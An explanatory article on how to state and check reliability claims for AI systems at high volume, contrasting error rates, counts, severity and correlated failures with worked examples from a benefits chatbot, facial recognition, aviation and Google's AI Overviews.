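# How to State and Check Reliability Claims for AI Used at High Volume

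## What a reliability claim says and why volume matters

In engineering, a system's reliability is the chance that it will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Companies and public agencies that run AI systems often express it as a single percentage. That may be enough for a system with a few hundred users, but not for one that handles millions of requests a day. At that volume, even a tiny failure rate can produce many failures, and the percentage doesn't show how severe they are or whether they happen together.

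In an invented example, a government agency runs a public benefits assistant, a chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day about housing support, disability payments and similar topics. It gets only 0.1% of them wrong, but that is 10,000 wrong answers a day, or about one every nine seconds. One request in a million ends in a grave error, which comes to 10 a day and about 3,650 a year. Governments do run chatbots of this general kind. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, reported both right and wrong answers from one.

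### The basic terms

A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a written definition of what the system must do or must not do. If the agency has written that the assistant must state filing deadlines correctly, then a reply that gives 31 March for a deadline of 1 March is a failure. A curt reply counts as a failure only if the agency has also written a rule about tone. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which failures could occur. The agency would naturally count requests, but it could also count users or completed applications, and a carmaker would count miles. *Operating conditions* are the users, inputs, tools and settings that a claim covers. For example, a claim might cover adults who type their questions in English or Spanish, with the assistant connected to the current benefit rules. That claim would not cover a telephone line that the agency opens next month.

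The *error rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure, here 10,000 out of 10 million, or 0.1%. The *error count* is the number of failures across the whole deployment in a stated period, here 10,000 a day.

*Severity* is how much harm a failure does, measured on a scale fixed in advance. An out-of-date office address costs a claimant a bus fare. If the assistant tells an eligible tenant that she has no right to housing support, and she never applies, she may lose her home. Here, a "grave" error is one that severe. *Correlated failures* are failures that occur together more often than independent failures would. If an overnight update loads last year's income limits, thousands of people with incomes near the limit get the same wrong answer that morning.

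### What a claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a reliability claim is valid only if it has a failure definition, an operational envelope (their term for operating conditions) and documented evidence. They call these three requirements the "reliability triangle". They require the failure definition to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an assistant that gives the right answer after opening a stranger's file has failed. The envelope must specify the intended users, the mix of inputs, the tools the system relies on, and how far the claim allows for drift and hostile users. The evidence must combine tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

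Suppose the agency's website describes the assistant as "99.9% accurate". The claim leaves out all three corners, although it matches the 0.1% error rate and looks complete.

A reliability claim first needs to define failure. "99.9% accurate" could mean that 99.9% of replies contained no false statement, that 99.9% of claimants learned what they were entitled to, or only that 99.9% of requests got a reply. Engineers who run large online services often report the last of these, with figures such as 99.9% or 99.999%. They call it availability, which Google's *Embracing Risk* defines as the share of requests that succeed. *RTP-LLM* (2026), a paper on the software Alibaba uses to serve language models, reports a similar measure. Once the service had matured, fewer than one request in 10,000 failed on almost every day the paper tracks. Almost all the failures in its breakdown were lost connections,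 timeouts, execution errors, overload, exhausted memory or trouble with cached data. A false reply delivered without a technical error would count as a success. The measure is sensible for serving software, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it for a rate of wrong answers.

A dispute in Texas shows that the definition of failure can have legal and financial consequences. Pieces Technologies sells hospitals AI software that summarises and drafts clinical notes, and it advertised a hallucination rate (how often the software produces incorrect or misleading output) of less than one in 100,000. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, recounts that the state attorney general's office judged the figures probably inaccurate and deceptive. The company denied any misrepresentation and settled by agreeing to clear disclosures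 about its metrics. Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, printed the company's reply that its rates belonged to a risk classification based on severity and that the industry had no common classification for such errors. The benefits assistant helps explain both positions, because its operator could advertise one failure in a thousand or one in a million, and each figure would be true under its own definition of failure.

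The missing operating conditions matter just as much. Workado, a company that sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found 53% accuracy, little better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, the model's training had prepared it only for academic writing. Even if the tool was 98% accurate on student essays, someone checking blog posts could not rely on that figure. The benefits assistant could have the same problem if its 99.9% was measured on simple questions in English and its users mostly had complicated ones in other languages.

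The phrase "99.9% accurate" leaves out who checked the answers, how many they checked, and when. The FTC's final order against Workado allows the company to make claims about its detectors' effectiveness only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence supports a claim only while conditions stay materially the same, so changing the model, prompt, policy or tool means documenting the change and retesting whatever it affects. A benefits assistant whose rules change every budget year would need new evidence at least that often.

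A more specific claim might read, "Caseworkers checked a random sample of replies to typed questions in English and Spanish from adult residents in the first week of November. They compared the replies with the benefit rules and found that 0.1% misstated a rule, a deadline or an amount." The claim would also need the sample size and a confidence interval, a range that shows how much chance in the sampling could have affected the result.

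Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the classical definition of reliability does not transfer directly to AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools such as browsers and databases. An agent can reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, so it can be unclear what counts as a failure. It can meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed pattern of demand over which to calculate a rate. Its surroundings also keep changing. They prefer to measure behaviour now, by repeating tasks, rewording instructions and injecting faults, while formal definitions are still being developed. That seems right for a general-purpose agent working on the open web. The benefits assistant is an easier case because it has one job, official rules to check its answers against, and a log of 10 million real requests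 a day from which the agency can learn what people ask. Its conditions change too, but the agency can handle that by dating the claim and renewing it.

### Two formulas

Two short formulas connect a rate to a volume. Write *p* for the probability that a single request fails and *n* for the number of requests. The expected number of failures is

np

For the assistant, that is 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 errors of all kinds a day and 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 grave errors a day. Google does the same calculation for a service with 2.5 million requests a day, which can return 250 errors a day and still meet a 99.99% target.

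The chance of at least one failure takes one more step. A single request succeeds with probability 1 − p. If requests fail independently of one another, the chance that all n succeed is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For grave errors, with p at one in a million, the two formulas give:

| Requests | Expected grave errors | Chance of at least one |
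|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million (one day) | 10 | 99.995% |

A team that tries the assistant on 1,000 questions before launch will almost certainly see no grave error, but one is almost certain to occur on the first day of full service, even though the assistant has not changed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this as a general weakness of testing, because evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed language models process billions a day. Small tests can miss common errors too. If an assistant makes an error on one question in a thousand, a test of 1,000 questions will show no errors about 37% of the time.

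Real requests carry different risks. A question about office hours is safer than one about how a divorce affects a pension. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability of failure, multiply the chances of success, and subtract the product from one. When every query has the same p, this reduces to the formula above. When the risks differ but are all small, using the average p gives nearly the same answer.

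The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, which can be badly wrong. The expected count, np, doesn't need that assumption, because averages add up whether or not failures are linked. Imagine a version of the assistant that makes no grave errors on ordinary days but, on average one day in a thousand, receives a faulty update and makes 10,000 of them. Its long-run average is still 10 a day, and its rate is still one in a million. Yet the chance of a grave error on any given day is 0.1%, while the formula gives 99.995%.

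An operator can make the same assumption when adding a safety check. Suppose the assistant errs on one question in a thousand, and so does a second AI model that answers the same questions as a check. Multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that both are wrong at once, but only if their errors are independent. If both models misread the pension rules in the same way, they will tend to err on the same questions, and in the worst case both will be wrong on one question in a thousand. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without support for independence, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model had a strong tendency to fail together.

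### Four forms of statement

An operator can describe the assistant's failures by their rate, count, severity or clustering. Each describes a different aspect of the failures, and someone who has only one of them can make predictable mistakes.

| Form of statement | Example from the assistant | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.1% of requests | The average risk of a single request; allows comparison between large and small systems | How many people the errors reach, how badly, and whether all at once |
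| Error count | 10,000 errors a day | The total load of wrong answers that people must live with or put right | Whether the system is error-prone or merely busy |
| Severity | 10 grave errors a day | How much serious harm lies among the minor slips | Whether the grave errors share a cause; how sound the severity scale is |
| Joint failures | The most people that one faulty update has misled in a day | How bad a single event can get | The steady background of separate errors |

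Self-driving cars supply a real case of the trap in bare counts. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, occasions on which a test car left autonomous mode, on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most of the four companies they compared, 224, and Zoox had 58. Once they divided by distance, Waymo had the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles, and Zoox the highest, 0.593. Waymo had simply driven much farther. (A disengagement is not a crash, and neither figure measures crashes.)

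A success rate does not measure how much harm the failures cause. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. They leave their safety measure out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare, severe failures.

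Both an error rate and an error count can leave out when the errors happened. Google asks its engineers whether a constant low rate of failures or an occasional full outage is worse for a service, and points out that the two may produce the same number of errors with vastly different effects. If the benefits assistant gave everyone a wrong answer for one hour, with traffic spread evenly over the day, and then made no mistakes for six weeks, more than 400,000 people would get wrong answers in that hour, but the error rate for the whole period would be about 0.1%.

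## Choosing what counts as a failure and what to divide by

Anyone who writes a reliability claim has to decide what to count as a failure and what to divide the count by. Either choice can change the published figure by a large factor, even though the system stays the same.

### Writing the failure definition

Suppose the benefits agency defines a failure as a reply that misstates a rule, a deadline or an amount. Caseworkers who grade replies against that definition will soon meet cases it doesn't settle. The assistant may decline to answer. It may explain a rule correctly but misspell the name of the form. Or it may give accurate advice about housing support but never mention that the claimant also qualifies for help with heating bills.

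Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or hands the case to a person. This is sensible, but under that rule alone, an assistant that refused every question would have a perfect record. Suppose the agency tells the assistant to pass its two million hardest questions a day to caseworkers, and wrong answers fall from 10,000 to 4,000. The error rate drops to 0.04% of all requests, or 0.05% of the eight million that the assistant still answers, but two million people a day now have to wait for a caseworker. To keep refusals from making the assistant look more reliable than it is, the agency can publish the refusal rate beside the error rate and count a refusal as a failure whenever the answer is clear from the benefit rules.

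Counting harmless slips as failures can hide changes in more serious errors. If 0.1% of replies misstate a rule and 1% contain a spelling mistake, counting both gives an error rate of about 1.1%. If the number of misstated rules then doubled, the rate would rise only to about 1.2%. It is better to report slips separately. The agency should list what counts as a slip before grading starts, or graders will be tempted to classify an awkward error as one.

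Omissions are the hardest failures to grade, since every sentence in the reply may be true. The definition of failure has to state what the assistant must mention, and the grader has to know enough about the claimant to see what is missing.

An answer can also be right by luck, for example when two mistakes in a calculation cancel out. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if its reasoning was invalid. For a public claim about the benefits assistant, it seems reasonable to count only errors that reach the claimant. The agency's engineers should still track the lucky answers, because the same faulty reasoning may give the next claimant a wrong amount.

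### Picking the unit of exposure

One day of the assistant's work can produce several different figures. Assume that each reply contains five factual claims, a wrong reply contains one wrong claim, and a claimant asks 20 questions during an application.

| Unit of exposure | Failures | Who would want the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | 0.02% | Someone deciding whether to trust a single sentence |
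| Request | 0.1% | Someone deciding whether to trust a reply |
| Application of 20 requests | Up to 2% with at least one wrong answer | A claimant |
| Hour of service | About 417 wrong answers | The manager who staffs the corrections desk |

The 2% figure (1 − 0.999^20) assumes that errors are independent. If errors are concentrated among the same claimants, the share of applications affected could be as low as 0.1%. The agency can tell which figure is closer only if its logs link requests to applications.

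The factual claim is the easiest unit to game, because an operator could lower its failure rate per claim just by adding safe statements to its replies. This matters for products such as Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, where a single reply can contain many claims.

For other systems, Pan and colleagues suggest dividing by miles, task-hours or tool calls (each occasion on which an AI agent uses a tool such as a database). They also point out that operators rarely record exposure, so collections of AI incidents have counts but no rates. One of their examples is the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Nobody can work out how often this kind of failure happened without knowing the number of similar conversations.

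### Users in distress and failures by ChatGPT

A percentage with a clear numerator and denominator may still measure something other than failure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of ChatGPT users and messages that showed signs of mental distress. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* used that total to convert the user shares into numbers of people.

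| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 300 |

The people in the three rows overlap, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI gave no total for messages, so the last column shows only a count per million.

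For psychosis and mania, the share of users is about seven times the share of messages, because one worrying message in a week is enough to count a user. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, for example, the two shares would be consistent with each affected user sending ten messages that showed signs. The two shares can't be compared this way for suicide, because the user figure covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

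All of these figures measure the condition of the people who use ChatGPT. They would be the same if it had responded perfectly to every one of those people, or terribly. OpenAI published separate figures on the responses, after an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

| Type of conversation | Drop in substandard responses in live traffic | Acceptable responses on hard test cases, before and after | Drop in undesired responses compared with the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
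|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 8% of test cases that the new model still got wrong therefore can't be applied to 560,000 people to estimate about 45,000 failures a week. The live-traffic column describes real use but gives only relative changes. A 65% drop could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The figures are good evidence that ChatGPT improved, but they don't show how often it still failed.

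The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so on hard cases like these, experts can disagree about whether roughly one response in four is a failure. An operator should measure grader agreement for any new definition of failure. If trained graders often disagree, the wording needs more work before anyone publishes a rate to a decimal place.

### One fault with four percentages

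Even when everyone agrees on what went wrong, the choice of unit can make a fault look trivial or alarming. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One of them began in August 2025 and sent some requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs.

The bug at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August the company changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which unintentionally raised the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Vertex AI, the Google Cloud service that also offers Claude, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted between 27 August and 16 September.

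An earlier status notice, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), had described the problem as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was a fair description of the first weeks, but no one reading it would have expected that nearly a third of Claude Code's users had run into the bug.

The share of users affected is higher than the share of requests mostly because each user sends many requests. If every request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. The real rate varied, so this is only a rough guide, but programmers can easily send that many requests. A Claude Code user would want to know the share of users affected. An engineer looking for the cause would care more about the rate in the worst hour, and a company that buys Claude through Vertex AI would need the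 rate for that service. None of these four figures measures how much worse the misrouted replies were.

### False alerts per face and per alert

Police forces that use live facial recognition scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. The software alerts officers when it finds a match. An alert is false if the software has matched the wrong person, and there are two obvious totals to divide the number of false alerts by.

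London's Metropolitan Police calculates its false alert rate for live facial recognition by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, but gives no rate per alert. The force's more recent log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, which is one false alert per roughly 270,000 faces, or one per 170 alerts.

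Two other trials show how much the measures can differ. Western Australia's police reported an error rate of 0.00065% of scans, and Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that a civil liberties group objected to how they calculated it. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) compares that figure with the rate per alert, 3.08%. Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police's system at London railway stations produced one alert in six months, which was false.

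| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2026 | 4.6 million | 2,900 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Western Australia Police | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | Under 0.0002% | 100% |

The railway trial has the best record of the three per face but the worst possible record per alert, because its only alert was false. One alert is far too few to estimate a rate from. The rate per face measures how likely the system is to wrongly flag a passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which also depends on how many wanted people walk past.

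The definition of a false alert matters here too. The Metropolitan Police log lists about 50 alerts under "True Alerts Unconfirmed", with no definition of the term. If all of them were false, the rate per alert would be about 2.3% instead of 0.6%. The log has no column for wanted people the cameras missed, so neither rate covers those misses. An average can also hide whether errors fall mostly on one group. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the force's 2025 figures involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. A proper comparison would need the number of faces scanned in each group.

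The log gives raw counts, so outsiders can calculate either rate and catch mistakes. For example, a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October had one false alert among 12,308 faces. The printed rate is 0.00008%, but the correct rate is 0.008%, a hundred times higher.

### Failures per demand and per hour

Safety engineers had to choose what to divide failures by long before AI. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. If the function is needed no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability that it fails dangerously when called on. If it is needed more often or continuously, the standard limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour. At the strictest of the four levels, the function must average fewer than one dangerous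 failure per 10,000 demands in the first case, or per 100 million hours in the second.

The reason for treating rarely used functions separately is that they can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a hidden fault develops at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test the valve every T hours. The chance that the valve is already broken grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. On average it is

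λT / 2

With one fault per million hours and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average chance of failure is about 0.4% per demand. Testing twice a year would halve it.

AI systems have parts like this. The benefits assistant might have a backup that switches it to fixed, pre-approved text if the database of benefit rules goes down. The agency may need the backup once a year, so the useful figure is the chance that it fails when needed. The agency can lower that chance by testing the backup more often. Failures per hour suit systems that act continuously, such as a self-driving car or an agent that works through the night on one instruction. That agent has received only one request, so a rate per request would not distinguish ten minutes of work from ten hours.

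The assistant's ordinary answers fit IEC 61508 less neatly. At about 417,000 requests an hour, they would clearly fall on the standard's hourly scale. Multiplying the failure probability per request by the number of requests per hour gives about 0.42 grave errors an hour across the service. That figure rises with traffic, so the rate per request is better for comparing versions of the assistant. An hourly figure also has to specify whether it covers the whole service or one user. A claimant who asks 20 questions in an hour runs a risk of about 20 in a million of a grave error, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the figure for the whole service.

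An operator who borrows these units shouldn't also claim one of the standard's levels. The levels apply to defined safety functions and also set requirements for how engineers design and test the system.

### Rules for choosing

The headline rate should use the unit in which people who could be harmed experience the risk. A claimant depends on a whole application, so the benefits agency should lead with the share of applications that received at least one wrong answer. False alerts per face is a fair headline for the police, since a passer-by is at risk each time they walk past a camera. Someone who passes the same camera on every trip to work might prefer a figure per year.

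Operators should then publish the rate in a second unit that gives information the first one leaves out. For the police, this would be false alerts per alert. The agency could add the rate per request, which lets readers compare the assistant with systems whose users ask more or fewer questions. Publishing the raw counts as well takes little effort and lets readers calculate rates in units that the operator didn't think of.

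Definitions should stay fixed from one report to the next. This is hard when a field is young, and OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its tools were still changing. When a definition has to change, the operator can grade the same sample under both the old and new definitions. Suppose the agency starts counting omissions and its error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the old definition still gives 0.1% on the same sample, readers can tell that the rate rose because the definition changed, not because the assistant got worse.

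## Stating error rates and error counts together

Once an operator has decided what counts as a failure and what to divide by, it can publish an error rate, an error count or both. People need the rate and the count for different decisions.

### What each figure is for

The benefits agency needs an error rate to decide whether a new model is better than its current one. It can give both models the same sample of questions and compare the shares they get wrong.

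The agency needs a count to predict complaints and to staff its corrections desk. If a caseworker takes 20 minutes to find and correct one wrong answer, correcting 10,000 a day takes about 3,300 hours, or 417 eight-hour shifts. Legal risk can also grow with the count. Bonk (2026) reported one case in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. A company facing similar claims needs to know how many false answers it has published.

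The error rate and the error count can move in opposite directions. If a new version of the benefits assistant halves the error rate, but usage triples because the agency has added pensions and child support, the number of errors rises by 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 10 million | 30 million |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Wrong answers a day | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Correction shifts a day | 417 | 625 |

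The error count changes by the factor for the rate times the factor for the volume, here ½ × 3 = 1.5. To keep wrong answers at 10,000 a day, the agency would have had to cut the rate to a third of its old level, about 0.033%. If it published only the rate, it could announce that errors had halved in a month when the number of wrong answers rose by half and its corrections desk fell behind.

### Aviation's weekly crash

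Aviation faced this problem in the 1990s. The accident rate for airliners had fallen steeply between 1950 and 1970 and then levelled off, while traffic kept growing. The 1997 final report of the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015 unless the world's accident rate fell.

As a rough example, at 1.5 major accidents per million flights, 17 million flights a year would result in about 26 accidents, and 35 million would result in just over 52, or one a week. A passenger boarding a plane would face the same risk in both years, even though someone reading the news would see twice as many crashes.

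The commission recommended a national goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents to a fifth of its level within ten years. If traffic doubled over the same period, that cut would reduce the number of fatal accidents by 60%, whereas halving the rate would only keep the number level. The Federal Aviation Administration later reported that fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and the projected weekly crashes did not happen. The projection assumed that the rate would stay the same, so this outcome doesn't make it wrong.

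An AI operator can do the same calculation before expanding a service. The benefits agency knows its error rate and can forecast its traffic, so it can publish the number of wrong answers it expects next year if the assistant doesn't improve.

### Working back from a total to a target

Aircraft designers also reason in the other direction, from a tolerable total to a target for each part. Regulators require a failure condition that would be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls, to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309, explains where the number came from:

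1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes occurred about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour.
2. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together get a budget of 10⁻⁷ an hour.
3. Nobody can check that total until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally, which gives each one 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ an hour.

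The target looks excessive for a single aircraft but makes more sense for a whole fleet. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years has less than a one in 10,000 chance of ever meeting a particular condition that occurs at this rate. But if every aircraft has 100 such conditions, their combined limit is 10⁻⁷ an hour, which still allows five accidents a year from system failures in a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year.

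The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft had 200 such conditions, each could meet its target and the total could still be twice the budget. Because the budget is a rate, it allows ten accidents a year once the fleet flies 100 million hours a year. An operator that wants to limit the number of accidents has to lower the rate as flight hours increase.

The benefits agency could use the same method. Suppose it decides it can tolerate one grave error a day. At 10 million requests a day, that allows a rate of one in 10 million, a tenth of the present rate. If its engineers list 20 ways a grave error could arise, such as an outdated income table or a mistranslated question, splitting this error budget equally allows each a rate of one in 200 million. If traffic tripled, each allowance would fall to one in 600 million. The agency might sensibly divide the budget unequally,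 since some causes are much easier to fix than others.

### Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

The benefits agency can count its own requests, but outsiders who want an error count for someone else's system usually have to calculate it from estimates. A widely repeated error count for Google's AI Overviews shows how much can go wrong with this method.

The *New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI overviews. The newspaper's article, reprinted by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article concluded that the overviews gave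 tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If 10% of them produced a wrong answer, there would be 57 million wrong answers an hour, the figure that TechSpot printed. But many searches show no overview at all. The calculation needs three inputs: the number of searches an hour (*N*), the share that show an overview (*a*) and the share of those overviews that are wrong (*e*). The number of wrong overviews an hour is

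N × a × e

The estimate of 57 million sets *a* to 100%. Lower values give much smaller counts:

| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews an hour | Wrong at 9% | Wrong at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (assumed) | 571 million | 51 million | 57 million |
| 48% (Semrush) | 274 million | 25 million | 27 million |
| 43% (Similarweb) | 245 million | 22 million | 25 million |
| 13.7% (academic audit) | 78 million | 7 million | 8 million |

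Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports the shares from Semrush and Similarweb, two companies that analyse web traffic. Chandler's *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (2026) uses Oumi's results to estimate up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. That is half the total that a 9% error rate on every search would produce, which would fit an assumption that about half of searches show an overview. Readers could therefore find two totals based on the same test, one more than twice the other.

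The number of searches is the most reliable of the three inputs, although it is probably too low by now. Google (2025) reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, based on internal data from January 2025. Daily Tribune (2026) repeated the figure 14 months later and reported that the volume was still growing.

### The audit behind the 13.7%

The lowest share in the table comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected trending queries from Google's public list and had a program type each one into a fresh browser with no search history. Overviews appeared for 7,583 of the 55,393 queries (13.7%). Removing repeated queries raised the share to 16.0%.

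Trending queries, which are searches with high or suddenly rising interest, poorly represent Google searches as a whole. Just over half of the sample was about sports, and fewer than 10% of those queries produced an overview. Health queries made up only 0.5% of the sample and produced overviews 27% of the time. The audit also gave every query the same weight, whether a thousand people or a million had typed it.

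The wording of a query mattered even more than its topic. Questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, and other queries 9.5%. At these rates, overviews would appear for 15% of all Google searches if questions made up 10% of them, and for 26% if questions made up 30%. Xu and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent all search traffic, especially rarer and less urgent queries. The higher estimates from July may therefore reflect a different mix of queries, a real expansion of the feature since April, or both.

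Multiplying 13.7% by Oumi's error rate is also a problem because the two numbers describe different searches. Oumi's test consisted entirely of factual questions, and when a search returned no overview, its program tried again. The 13.7% comes mostly from searches for short phrases about sports and entertainment. The formula should use the error rate among the overviews people actually see, which neither study measured.

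### How sound the error rate is

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied to the first point that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a smaller, corrected version that Google prefers. A difference of three percentage points is small relative to accuracy but would be a third of a 9% error rate. The comparison was also of Gemini models, not AI Overviews.

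Google's second objection is stronger. Webb describes the questions as challenging, so ordinary searches might well produce fewer errors. But Oumi checked only whether an overview answered the question correctly. An overview that got the date right passed even if it added a false detail about the same event, so the test could also have missed errors.

The February breakdown covers only the 1,609 questions for which Oumi could assess both the overview and its sources, and about 137 of the answers were wrong. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged the answers, and people checked a small sample by hand. The 9% figure may still be a good estimate for questions of this kind, but it is a weak basis for a statement about 5 trillion searches.

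The test is more useful for comparing versions. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%. That is a difference of only about eight questions, but the larger test also showed a drop. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Similarweb's estimate of the share of searches with an overview rose from about 15% to 43% over a similar period. If the error rate fell from 15% to 9% while coverage grew that much, wrong overviews would have risen from about 2.3% of all searches to 3.9%, an increase of roughly 70%. This is only a rough illustration because the dates don't match exactly, but Google may well have improved its overviews and still shown people more wrong answers.

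### Unsupported claims and false claims

The audit also produced its own error rate, which could be mistaken for the one the formula needs. Xu and colleagues had an AI model split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each with the pages that the overview cited. The model judged 11.0% of the claims to be unsupported.

| Result of the check | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported directly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
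| Not found in the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

The largest group of unsupported claims consists of those the program didn't find in the cited pages, and many of them may be true. The program couldn't read social media and video sites, which the overviews often cited. If those sites supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the program read them. The auditors therefore treat their figure for missing or contradicted claims as an upper limit.

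A supported claim can also be false. Thomas Germain, a podcast host at the BBC, published a blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, according to the Miami Herald article, Google was listing him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and citing his victory. The claim that he won would have passed a check against the cited page.

The 11.0% is also in the wrong unit for the formula, which counts overviews. It is a share of claims, and an average overview contained 13 claims. About 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, but using that figure would treat an overview with one untraceable detail as a wrong answer.

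Rates of unsupported claims also depend heavily on the checker. Oumi found that a third of the claims in its sample of overviews were unsupported, three times the audit's share, but it used different questions and checked claims against the passages Google had highlighted, whereas the audit used the full pages. Checkers can disagree widely even on the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two automated checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One rated 28.8% of them unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were rated unsupported by both.

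If hard factual questions are a fair guide to the error rate of AI Overviews, the available inputs give an estimate of 7 million to 27 million wrong answers an hour in 2026. Google could make this estimate unnecessary by publishing how many overviews it shows and the error rate in a random sample of them. Xu and colleagues call for similar measures, including performance targets for each topic and data access for independent auditors.

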